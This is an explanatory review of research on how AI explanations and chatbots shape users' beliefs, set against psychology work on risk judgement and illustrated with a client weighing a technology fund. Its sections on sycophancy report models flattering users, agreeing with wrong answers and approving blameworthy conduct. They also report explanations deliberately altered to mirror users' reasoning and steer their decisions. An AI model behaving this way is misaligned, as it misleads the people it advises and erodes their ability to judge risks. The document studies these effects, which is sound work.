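Batista and Griffiths then gave a version of Wason's number puzzle to 557 people recruited online. They changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even". Everyone saw 2-4-6, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of numbers, and they stated and rated a rule again, for three rounds in all. Unlike Wason's students, these participants could not make up their own sets, so the chatbot controlled all of their evidence.

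The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions between five groups:

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that break the participant's rule, such as 2-8-14 for "rises by two" | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking, with no instruction about numbers | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fit the participant's rule, such as 8-10-12 for "rises by two" | 8.4% |
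| Run the game, with no further instruction | 5.9% |

Confidence changed as the calculation predicts. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points among people who saw confirming sets and 5.4 points among those who used the unmodified chatbot. It fell by an average of 20.6 points among those who saw disconfirming sets and 56.8 points among those who saw random ones. The rise in the confirming group was not due to people finding the rule, since among participants who never found it, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sets and fell by 15.8 points with disconfirming ones.

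The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sets than with disconfirming ones. The rates were 8.4 and 14.1 per cent, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.143). Fewer people found the rule with the unmodified chatbot than with the disconfirming one on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043), although the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. The largest gap, 23.6 points between random sets and the unmodified chatbot (with an interval from 13 to 34 points), is much too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from an exploratory comparison that was not among the main predictions.

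The theory can explain why random sets helped more than disconfirming ones. A chatbot that tries to refute the participant still chooses its evidence based on her guess. The set 2-8-14 rules out "rises by two" but still fits "even numbers in equal steps". A random set such as 40-6-18 rules out both, and every rule that requires the numbers to rise.

More people dropped out of the random group, which complicates the comparison. In that group, 16.1 per cent of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. They may have given up because the numbers made no sense to them, and they might well have failed to find the rule had they stayed. If about 16 per cent of the random group also gave no final rule, and all of them would have got it wrong, the group's discovery rate would be about 25 per cent. That is still roughly four times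 the rate with the unmodified chatbot, so drop-out alone cannot explain the gap.

Even with random sets, seven in ten participants failed to find the right rule. The sets were better at making participants doubt wrong rules than at helping them find the right one. That doubt has some value, since a person who knows she has not found the answer has a reason to keep looking.

It is less clear why the unmodified chatbot did so badly. Its results for both discovery and confidence were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming chatbot, within fairly wide limits, and Batista and Griffiths infer that it too was sampling from the participant's hypothesis. But a chatbot that ignored the participant's guess and simply continued the obvious pattern, writing 8-10-12 after 2-4-6, would often have produced the same sets. Batista and Griffiths list something close to this as a possible cause,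 and the two explanations cannot be told apart from the outcomes alone. Flattery does not seem to have been the problem, because participants whose chatbot praised them found the rule no less often than those with the unmodified one.

The puzzle is abstract, nobody had much at stake, and a list of numbers is not an explanation of advice. However, the adviser's rationale for the fund may well consist of examples, such as two years in which technology shares outperformed house prices. If the adviser chose those examples to suit what the client had said, the same calculation applies.

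### Explanations that borrow the user's reasons

An explanation can also match a user's beliefs about which facts matter, regardless of the conclusion it supports. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied this using explanations that list the factors influencing a prediction, as LIME and SHAP do. Laypeople played an investment game, and property professionals estimated asking prices for real German flats. Some participants decided alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw a prediction with the factors that influenced it.

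The explanations changed how people weighed information and also altered their mental models, or their general understanding of how the factors relate to the outcome. The change carried over into decisions in related areas. People adjusted their mental models in a way that favoured what they already believed, so misconceptions could survive an explanation that contradicted them, and even build up. If the client thinks that past returns predict future ones, a factor list with "recent returns: +5" may strengthen that belief more than a list without that factor would weaken it.

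Bauer and colleagues left open what would happen if someone deliberately edited the list to match the user. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 participants. Participants first made a series of decisions without help, which the researchers used to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact. Then, in each of 50 rounds, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and made a final decision. The researchers altered only the explanations and left the AI's predictions unchanged.

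They altered them by blending two sets of weights:

weight shown = α × user's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight

At α = 0 the explanation shows the AI's own criteria, and at α = 1 it shows the user's criteria as if they were the AI's. Suppose an AI predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The AI gives education a weight of 0.5, working hours 0.3 and age 0.2, while the user gives education 0.1, hours 0.7 and age 0.2. At α = 0.75 the explanation shows a weight of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.20 for education and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60 for hours, with age still at 0.2. The user comes away believing that the AI relied mainly on working hours, as she would have, when it actually relied mainly on education. The explanation is now closer to her criteria and less faithful to the AI's, but the prediction is the same.

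Each participant saw explanations at five levels of α, ten times each, and the effect differed between the three tasks:

| Task | Agreement with the AI's advice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over 50,000 dollars a year? | Rose at α of 0.75 and above | |
| Would this person want a second date? | Rose at α of 0.75 and above, and also at 0.25 | |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | No significant change | Trust and satisfaction rose, most clearly at α of 0.75 and above |

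The increase at 0.25 in the dating task is hard to interpret, because the researchers report none at 0.5, and a real effect of blending should not normally disappear there. The result at 0.75 and above is more persuasive because it appeared in two quite different tasks.

In the reoffending task, people were more satisfied with the AI and trusted it more when its explanation seemed to match their own reasoning, but they did not follow its advice more often. They may have been more careful because a defendant's freedom was at issue. Yang and colleagues still see a risk that the extra trust could make people rely on the AI too much without noticing.

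The other two tasks show that an explanation can support a user's criteria while contradicting her conclusion. If she has decided that someone earns less than 50,000 dollars and the AI disagrees, an explanation built on her criteria suggests that the AI applied her method and got a different answer, so she may well conclude that she made a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that matched explanations make people easier to lead toward the AI's prediction, not that they entrench people's decisions. Yang and colleagues add that matching made participants more uniformly susceptible, so individual differences protected them less.

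After the experiment, the researchers told participants what they had done. For the reoffending task, 71.8 per cent objected to the practice, and 95.2 per cent thought a system should disclose it. Participants were more tolerant when the task was a matter of taste, but still expected disclosure.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can involve selected examples, borrowed reasons or plain approval. In a 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths cite, a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

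In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement from a chatbot affects political opinions. In three experiments, 3,285 participants briefly discussed topics such as abortion and gun control with chatbots. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's view and others to challenge it. Talking with the validating chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and raised their opinion of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

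The effect of the chatbots that challenged users is less clear. According to the study's abstract, they made attitudes less extreme and less certain. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, a news account of the same research, reports that they did neither compared with a control group that had chatted about cats and dogs. Both could be accurate if the challenged users moderated their views but the control group did so nearly as much, or if the analysis changed between versions of the preprint.

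The study also separated the facts a chatbot presented from the approval it expressed. One-sided facts accounted for people's views becoming more extreme and more certain, while approval accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This agrees with the number puzzle, where praise did not obviously stop people from finding the rule. A chatbot could therefore entrench its users' opinions without complimenting them, by selecting which facts to present. Compliments may still matter indirectly, because people choose to return to chatbots they enjoy.

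Participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Biased assimilation usually concerns how people judge the quality of evidence, but here people judged the source by whether it agreed with them. The client would probably notice if a chatbot constantly disagreed with her about technology funds, and start to discount what it told her. She is much less likely to scrutinise one that always agrees.

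Political attitudes are hard to score as right or wrong, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used personal disputes, where a chatbot's verdict can be compared with other people's. The study took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but eleven leading models approved of the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

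They followed this with three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference that approval made, on scales from 1 to 7:

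| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were, unsurprisingly, smaller when the dispute was real, since people know more about their own conflicts than about one they have just read about. An increase of one point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation is still considerable. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

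Approving replies influenced people's judgements just as much whether or not the tone was warm, and whether the author was labelled as an AI or a human, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission is selective in the same way as a list of good years, and it would leave a reader surer that she was right even if she discounted the praise. People who thought the adviser was objective responded more strongly to approval, and many participants described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

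These experiments compare approval with criticism and have no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from approval making people surer that they were right, from criticism making them less sure, or from both. If criticism explains most of the difference, people who used the sycophantic chatbot mainly missed a useful correction. The result for the other party in the dispute is much the same either way, but only making people surer counts as reinforcement in the strict sense.

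### Explanations that leave beliefs alone or change them

Contradictory explanations could invite confirmation bias, since readers can accept whichever one fits what they already believe. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Each of 213 participants judged whether eight claims were true. Most participants then read AI-written explanations and judged the claims again. "Content" explanations discussed a claim's wording, and "social" explanations discussed who had made it and where. For the true claim that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval, the content explanation warned that an absolute word like "no" can signal oversimplification, while the social explanation pointed out that the speaker was the state's governor, who should know.

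The researchers removed the AI's overall verdict on each claim, leaving only the explanations. Participants who saw no explanation judged 57.7 per cent of the claims correctly. Accuracy was 73.1 per cent with content explanations, 70.6 per cent with social ones and 85.1 per cent with two explanations that agreed with each other. It was 60.6 per cent with two that conflicted, not significantly better than with none, but participants rated the conflicting pair as more useful than either kind of explanation alone.

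Gong and colleagues suspected that people liked the conflicting pair because one of the two explanations always supported them. If so, these participants should have changed their minds less often than others and grown more confident in the judgements they kept, but neither effect was significant. Whichever explanations they read, people mostly kept their first judgement and became only slightly more confident.

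This is evidence against a large effect, but with about 40 to 45 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest one. It also compared conflicting explanations only with other explanations, so it can't rule out a bias that affected all of them equally. It is also unclear how agreeing explanations could have lifted accuracy to 85 per cent if people rarely changed their minds. Either many judgements did change in that group, or its claims were easier from the start.

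The second study by Gong and colleagues could not repeat the test because participants gave no judgement before reading. Participants instead described their reasoning in their own words. Some said the explanations had strengthened their first impression. Others said they had become less sure, or had changed sides after finding gaps in an argument they had initially preferred.

Other work shows that explanations can overcome a user's expectations. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked people to predict a language model's answers to questions about short passages, whether or not those answers were correct. They had trained one model to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that word as its answer. Asked when the Latin version of a word was first recorded, it would answer "recorded".

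Participants who saw no explanations predicted this model's answer correctly only 16 per cent of the time. They gave the true answer as their prediction 48 per cent of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. Participants who also saw the ten words that had most influenced the model predicted its answer correctly 58 or 69 per cent of the time, depending on which of two methods was used to identify the words. People had assumed that the model read as they did, and seeing what it responded to corrected them. Nobody had much invested in this belief about a machine, so it was probably easier to change than a view on gun control or on a quarrel with a friend.

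The broadest evidence against simple reinforcement comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved people away from the option they first leaned towards. This held for moral and non-moral questions, simple and complex ones, and matters of fact and taste. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite.

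The AI in this experiment had a measured level of sycophancy typical of leading models. It flattered people and offered more considerations for their leaning than against it. As the other experiments would suggest, people moved away from their leanings less when the AI was more sycophantic, but the information in the advice usually outweighed the effect of sycophancy.

This result is compatible with the chatbot studies because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, and Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take a side. Schwardmann compared people's choices with their own initial leanings, using an AI that favoured those leanings without suppressing everything else. Batista and Griffiths also assume in their calculation that the chatbot's examples carry no information about the world, whereas ordinary advice usually carries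 some.

Studies conflict on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred validating chatbots, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people trusted approving chatbots more and were more likely to want to use them again. Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, and did not seek AI advice more often in the tasks where it was more polarising. The results may differ because the studies compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives, and a less flattering chatbot is easier to like than one instructed to argue.

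The adviser's effect on the client depends largely on whether it mentions anything she had not already considered. Five familiar reasons for buying the technology fund may add little to her confidence, while learning that the fund has twice lost a third of its value could stop her from buying it. An adviser that leans towards her view but mentions those losses may leave her less committed to the fund than she was before she asked.

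## What does it mean to overvalue a goal relative to future risk?

Psychology has no single established bias called goal over-valuation, but several effects that psychologists and economists study separately could produce it. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) notes that researchers have identified more than 200 behavioural biases, some with several names, and that there is no systematic way to group them. It is more useful to ask at which point in a decision a goal could get too much weight than to look for one named bias.

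### A rule for comparing a goal with a harm

A simple rule is to accept an option if

G > w × p × L

In the rule, G is the value of the goal to the person deciding, p is the probability of harm, L is how bad the harm would be, and w is the weight she gives to harm that comes later. If w is 1, a loss next year matters as much to her as the same loss today. In Carli and colleagues' phrase "possible and future risks", "possible" corresponds to p and "future" to w.

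Suppose the bank's client puts everything on one scale. She values the better chance of affording her flat at 100 and rates the loss of a third of her deposit at 400. The chance of that loss is 30 per cent, and she gives later harm a weight of 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.3 × 400 = 108, which is more than 100, so she should leave the money in her savings account. One mistake in any of the four terms is enough to reverse the decision:

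| Term she gets wrong | Her figure | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 against 108 | Keep the savings |
| Value of the goal (G) | 120, not 100 | 120 against 108 | Buy the fund |
| Probability of the loss (p) | 0.2, not 0.3 | 100 against 72 | Buy the fund |
| Size of the loss (L) | 300, not 400 | 100 against 81 | Buy the fund |
| Weight of later harm (w) | 0.6, not 0.9 | 100 against 72 | Buy the fund |

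An observer who sees only the purchase can't tell which mistake she made, or whether she made one. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because accurate figures on past losses could correct her estimate of p but wouldn't help a client who knows the odds and doesn't care what happens after this year.

The rule simplifies the decision by including only one harm and treating the gain as immediate and certain. It also assumes that she can judge each term separately, so that how much she wants the flat does not affect her estimate of the odds. Much of the relevant research concerns cases where that last assumption fails.

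### Judging risk by how good something feels

In the world, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because people ban or abandon activities that are both dangerous and useless. But people see riskier activities as less beneficial. Smoking seems risky and not very beneficial, while vaccines and X-rays seem beneficial and not very risky. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, linked this pattern to a person's overall evaluation of an activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low.

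Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, which means judging risks and benefits by how good or bad something feels. If the client warms to the fund, G goes up while p or L goes down, so small changes in each can reverse the comparison. Raising G by 4 per cent and lowering p by 4 per cent would change her figures from 100 against 108 to 104 against 103.7.

The correlation alone does not show that people rely on feelings, because they might answer both questions with a verdict on balance, using "risky" to mean "riskier than it is worth". To test for reliance on feelings, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. They gave about half the students only five seconds or so for each rating, expecting people in a hurry to rely more on feelings. For each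 item, they then checked whether the students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. When they instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and of borderline significance.

Their other experiment more closely resembles reading an explanation. American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered either risks or benefits, and students were told that the other side existed but would not be covered. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Its benefit rating rose from 5.25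 to 6.02, although the text gave no information about benefits.

Individual answers were much less consistent than these averages. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same in 31 per cent, and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent. Affect may commonly influence such judgements, but it does not determine every reader's.

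Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not discuss:

| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
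| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

In the top row, which matters most for the client, praise for a technology's benefits made it seem safer. The size of this effect is uncertain because no group rated the technologies twice without reading anything in between. Risk ratings also fell slightly after people read that the benefits were low, although the theory predicts a rise. If repeating the question caused part of both drops, the 0.48-point gap between the two rows is a better guide to the text's influence than the full 0.62-point drop in the top row.

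Efendic and colleagues stress that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. Readers might reason that a well-run industry is both safer and more productive, or read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Inferring both safety and benefit from quality is sensible for many products. It is a poor guide to investments, where a higher expected return usually comes with a higher risk, yet Efendic and colleagues cite research that found the same inverse pattern in financial judgements.

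Sorting feelings into good and bad may also be too crude. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks pessimistically while angry people judged them optimistically, although both emotions are unpleasant. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), a close replication with 780 Americans, supported their theory for optimism in general and for positive events, but not for negative events or for people's preferences between risks. The replication also added hope, probably the emotion closest to the client's, and those results did not fit the theory either.

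### Thinking that harm happens to other people

A client with no particular feelings about the fund could still underestimate p because she thinks losses happen to other investors. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of 42 events, such as owning a home or having a heart attack, compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. He called this unrealistic optimism. A group can't be safer than its own average, so it seemed that many of the students had to be wrong.

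Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that the method can produce this result even when nobody is wrong. Suppose five of 100 students will get a disease, and each student knows whether they will get it. The average risk is 5 per cent. The 95 healthy students are 5 points below it and the other five are 95 points above it, so the differences cancel out. But the questionnaire uses a scale from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"). If the healthy students answer −1, the other five would have to answer +19 to balance them. The highest answer available is +3, so the group's average is at best −0.8, and a perfectly informed group looks optimistic.

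Small samples add to the problem, since a study of a rare disease may happen to include none of the people who will get it. These arguments show that an average below zero on such a scale is weak evidence that people are optimistic, though they do not show that people are realistic. The evidence is especially weak when the event is rare, as most of the harms in these studies are.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

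In a 2011 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery, then learned how common the event was among people like them, and then estimated again. A figure of 30 per cent is good news to someone who guessed 40 and bad news to someone who guessed 20. On average, people moved their estimates further towards the true figure after good news than after bad news. This asymmetric updating would explain how people stay optimistic after seeing statistics, and it would limit the value of showing the client how often funds like hers lose money.

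Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the task is unsuitable for detecting a bias. They used simulations and five experiments, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Part of their argument concerns people with good reason to think themselves safer or less safe than average. A person with strong locks should start with the average odds of robbery and multiply them by a likelihood ratio, a number that expresses how much her circumstances change the odds. Her ratio should be below one, while someone in a ground-floor flat with a broken window should use a ratio above one.

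Suppose both follow Bayes' rule perfectly and learn that the average risk is 30 per cent. The table shows how far their estimates of their own risk should move if they had previously thought the average was 40 per cent or 20 per cent:

| Likelihood ratio | Good news (had assumed 40%) | Bad news (had assumed 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safer than average) | Falls by 7.4 points | Rises by 6.5 points |
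| 1 (average) | Falls by 10 points | Rises by 10 points |
| 2 (less safe than average) | Falls by 11.0 points | Rises by 12.8 points |

The person with strong locks is not biased, even though she responds more to good news. A researcher who compared only the size of the two changes would call her an optimist.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that this explanation needs likelihood ratios that real participants do not have. In Shah and colleagues' simulation, 93 per cent of the simulated participants had ratios below one, and the average was 0.70. In Garrett and Sharot's own data from 32 people, the average was 1.12, and another research group had found an average of 1.55. People with ratios like these should respond about equally to good and bad news, or more to bad. The 32 participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after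 good. Many people could still have ratios well below one when the average is near one, and 32 is a small sample, but the critics now need to show that real participants have the ratios their explanation requires.

The same dispute also concerns how to classify news as good or bad. A participant may put her own risk of robbery at 10 per cent and the average person's at 40. If she then learns that the average is 30, the original method classifies this as bad news because 30 is higher than her estimate of her own risk, even though the average is lower than she thought. Garrett and Sharot report that two earlier studies asked for both estimates and still found the asymmetry after reclassifying the trials, because few trials were affected.

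The critics predict that if the asymmetry comes from the statistics of rare events, as Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains, people should look pessimistic when the rare event is something they want. Shah and colleagues reported that they did.

Garrett and Sharot objected that there are few reliable statistics for pleasant events, that Shah and colleagues had made theirs up, and that some of the events, such as receiving a present, happen to nearly everyone. They also simulated participants who gave random first estimates and then moved them a random distance towards the true figures. When most of the true figures were low, these participants seemed optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones. When the figures clustered around the middle of the scale, both effects disappeared.

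For a new study, researchers asked a sample of Americans which everyday events, from laughing at a joke to arguing with a relative, had happened to them in the past month. They used the answers as true figures for other people to learn, and found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

The random simulation partly supports both sides. It offers an explanation for the pessimism Shah and colleagues found, but also confirms their warning that the task can show a "bias" in people who have none. The new study avoids that fault, but it concerns minor events in the coming month, which are very different from losing part of a deposit. Discover suggested that the two sides design an experiment together.

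Researchers can avoid part of the problem by controlling how reliable the news is. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 students an IQ test and then imperfect feedback about how they had ranked. Because they set the feedback's error rate, they could calculate how much each message should have changed a student's belief. Students gave too much weight to positive feedback relative to negative feedback. This is stronger evidence of asymmetric updating, but it concerns people's opinion of their own intelligence, which they may guard more closely than their opinion of a fund.

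*A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports widespread "conservatism" relative to Bayes' rule, the tendency to revise beliefs less than the evidence warrants. This tendency applies to both good and bad news. But if the client starts out too hopeful about the fund, it will keep her too hopeful, whether or not she treats good and bad news differently.

### Believing what one wants to be true

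Unrealistic optimism describes estimates that are too favourable, whatever the reason. Wishful thinking is one specific reason, in which a person judges an outcome more likely because she wants it. To detect wishful thinking, researchers have to change how much people want an outcome while keeping the evidence the same.

Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed such experiments in 2007 and found less support for the idea than its popularity suggests. The clearest results came from card games. When people guess whether the next card will be a marked one, they say "yes" more often if a marked card wins them money. But a wrong guess carries no penalty, so a player can say "yes" out of hope while knowing the odds. The review found much weaker evidence that desire changes people's estimates of probability.

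Wishful thinking may depend on having a stake in the outcome, and a choice can create that stake. *Priors and Desires*, an economic model of wishful thinking, uses the example of a picnic, where the weather matters only to someone who goes. An optimist who decides to go therefore becomes more hopeful about the weather, which makes the decision look better than it did before. A pessimist who decides to go becomes less hopeful, which makes the decision look worse.

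While the client's money is in savings, the fund's losses wouldn't affect her, so she puts p at 0.3 and correctly weighs 100 against 108. If she buys the fund and hope then lowers her estimate to 0.2, she weighs 100 against 72. Either decision looks right to her once she has made it. If the model describes her correctly, an adviser who got her to buy on a whim would not need to keep persuading her afterwards.

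### Giving extra weight to the present

Present bias concerns w, the weight of later harm. Most people care somewhat less about the future than about today, and economists usually represent this with a constant δ. If δ is 0.95, each year of delay reduces the importance of an outcome by 5 per cent. Present bias adds another factor, β, which reduces the weight of everything that is not happening now. The weight of an outcome *t* years away is then

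w = β × δᵗ for any delay of a year or more, and w = 1 for the present.

Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 0.95, and a person can have a gain of 100 now at the cost of a certain harm of 150 next year. The harm has a weight of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so it counts as 85.5, and she accepts. If the same pair comes one year later, the gain counts as 0.57 × 100 = 57 and the harm as 0.6 × 0.95² × 150 = 81.2, and she declines:

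| Timing | Gain of 100 counts as | Harm of 150 counts as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain now, harm in one year | 100 | 85.5 | Accept |
| Gain in one year, harm in two | 57 | 81.2 | Decline |

She can predict today that she will decline next year's offer, but next year she will accept it, although she has learned nothing new. Ordinary impatience does not cause this reversal, because without β she would compare 100 with 142.5 and 95 with 135.4, and decline both times.

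With these amounts, the reversal happens only when present bias is fairly strong, with β no higher than about 0.70. People may also be less present-biased about money than about effort or pleasure. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found little present bias in choices between earlier and later payments, and more in choices about when to do tedious work.

Present bias also applies only indirectly to the client, because her goal lies in the future too. If she wants the flat in six years and the loss would come in three, β reduces the weight of both outcomes by the same proportion and cancels out of the comparison. Present bias can influence her only through something she would get today, such as relief at having a plan or an evening free of reading about other funds. It would be more dangerous in an app that offered her a loan for a holiday, where the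 pleasure comes soon and the repayments later.

### How people think once they have decided

All these effects depend on the client comparing the goal with the harm. She may not compare them at all if she has already settled on her goal. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a deliberative mindset, in which people are still choosing between goals and ask whether a goal is worth it, from an implemental mindset, in which they have chosen a goal and are working out when, where and how to act.

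In a 1990 study with Heinz Heckhausen and Ronald Steller, Gollwitzer had some participants weigh an unresolved personal decision and others plan a project they had already decided on. He then asked them to complete unfinished fairy tales. Their way of thinking carried over to these unrelated stories. People who had been weighing a decision tended to write about characters weighing theirs, and people who had been planning tended to write about characters taking action.

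It can also carry over to judgements of control and risk. In 1989 Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked people how much their actions controlled a light that came on regardless of what they did. When the light came on often, people in an implemental mindset overestimated their control more than those in a deliberative one. In 1995 Shelley Taylor and Gollwitzer found that people who had been deliberating saw themselves as more vulnerable to risks than people who had been planning, while those who had done neither typically fell in between. The researchers assigned people to deliberate or plan, so the difference can't simply mean that confident people make decisions sooner.

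The effect of the client's question "why this fund?" could therefore depend on when she asks it. If she is still choosing, a past loss of a third is a reason for or against buying. Once she has decided to buy, she may treat the same loss as a practical matter, to handle by investing in monthly instalments or by not looking at the balance too often. She might still state the probability and size of the loss correctly if asked, but neither figure affects her decision.

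This narrowing of attention is usually useful. People who reopened every decision at every obstacle would finish very little, and those who have compared their options carefully have good reason to stop deliberating. The narrowing becomes a problem when people commit before making that comparison, or don't revisit it when the facts change.

### When a strong preference is not an error

A client who wants the flat enough to put G at 150 should buy the fund, even though she knows she has a 30 per cent chance of losing a third of her deposit. She may need a room for a child, or care more about owning a home than about being comfortable later. Someone else might decline the same bet because their values differ, but that would not show that hers were mistaken.

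Her estimate of p should be based on the evidence. However much she wants the flat, her desire is not evidence about the share market, so it can justify accepting a 30 per cent risk but not calling it 20 per cent. G and L should mainly reflect her own considered preferences. If she values the flat at 150 while reading the rationale and at 100 again the next morning, with no new information, there is reason to doubt that the higher figure reflects what she values.

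The weight w is partly a matter of taste. A person can consistently care less about her life ten years from now, and economists who use the β–δ model do not treat a low δ as an error by itself. The reversal that β produces is harder to defend, because the person departs from a plan she made with the same information. Even then, someone has to decide whether the plan or the later choice better represents what she wants. A man who planned to save all year but spends the money on a friend's wedding might, on reflection, prefer the later choice.

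A record of risky choices is not enough to show that people overvalue a goal. Researchers also need to know what people thought the odds were, how much they valued the goal beforehand, and whether they would endorse the choice after seeing those odds and that value written down.

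## Can AI explanations make people neglect risks?

In experiments, AI chatbots have led people to choose worse products, in one case with real money at stake. It is less clear whether the chatbots did this by making people neglect risks, because the researchers mostly recorded what people chose or preferred, not how likely they thought a loss was.

### Two true explanations of one fund

Suppose the bank's adviser recommends the technology fund and can explain why in two ways:

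- "You want to buy a flat in six years. Over most six-year periods, this fund has grown faster than house prices, so it gives your deposit a good chance of keeping up."
- The same text, followed by: "The fund has also twice lost a third of its value. We estimate a 30 per cent chance of such a loss before you buy, which would reduce your 20,000 euros to about 13,300."

Both explanations are true. On the client's own considered figures, her goal (G) counted for 100 and the possible loss (w × p × L, the weight of later harm times its probability and size) for 108, so she should have kept her savings account. The longer explanation gives her p and most of what she needs to judge L, while the shorter one leaves her to estimate both. The omission changes nothing if she already knows the fund's record. Otherwise, she may guess too low or not think about losses at all, which has the same effect as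 setting p to zero.

Each term in the comparison is open to a different change in the text:

| Change to the explanation | Possible effect on her figures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Describe life in the new flat | G rises from 100 to 110 | 110 against 108 |
| Leave out the chance of a loss | p falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | 100 against 72 |
| Mention "some falls" but no amount in euros | L falls from 400 to 350 | 100 against 94.5 |
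| Stress that any loss would be years away | w falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 100 against 96 |

Any of these changes would lead her to buy, because her figures were already close. She switches once her estimate of p drops below G/(w × L), which is 100/(0.9 × 400), or about 28 per cent. If she had rated the loss at 800, her estimate would have to drop below 14 per cent, and a mistaken guess of 20 per cent would not change her decision. Choices are therefore a poor measure of neglected risk, because a slight distortion can reverse a close decision while a serious one may leave the decision unchanged.

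A warning can mislead too. If the adviser mentions the two past losses but not the 30 per cent estimate, the client might put p at 0.5. If she values the flat at 150, she would then refuse to buy it, because the expected loss at 0.5 is 180. At the true odds the expected loss is only 108, so she should buy it.

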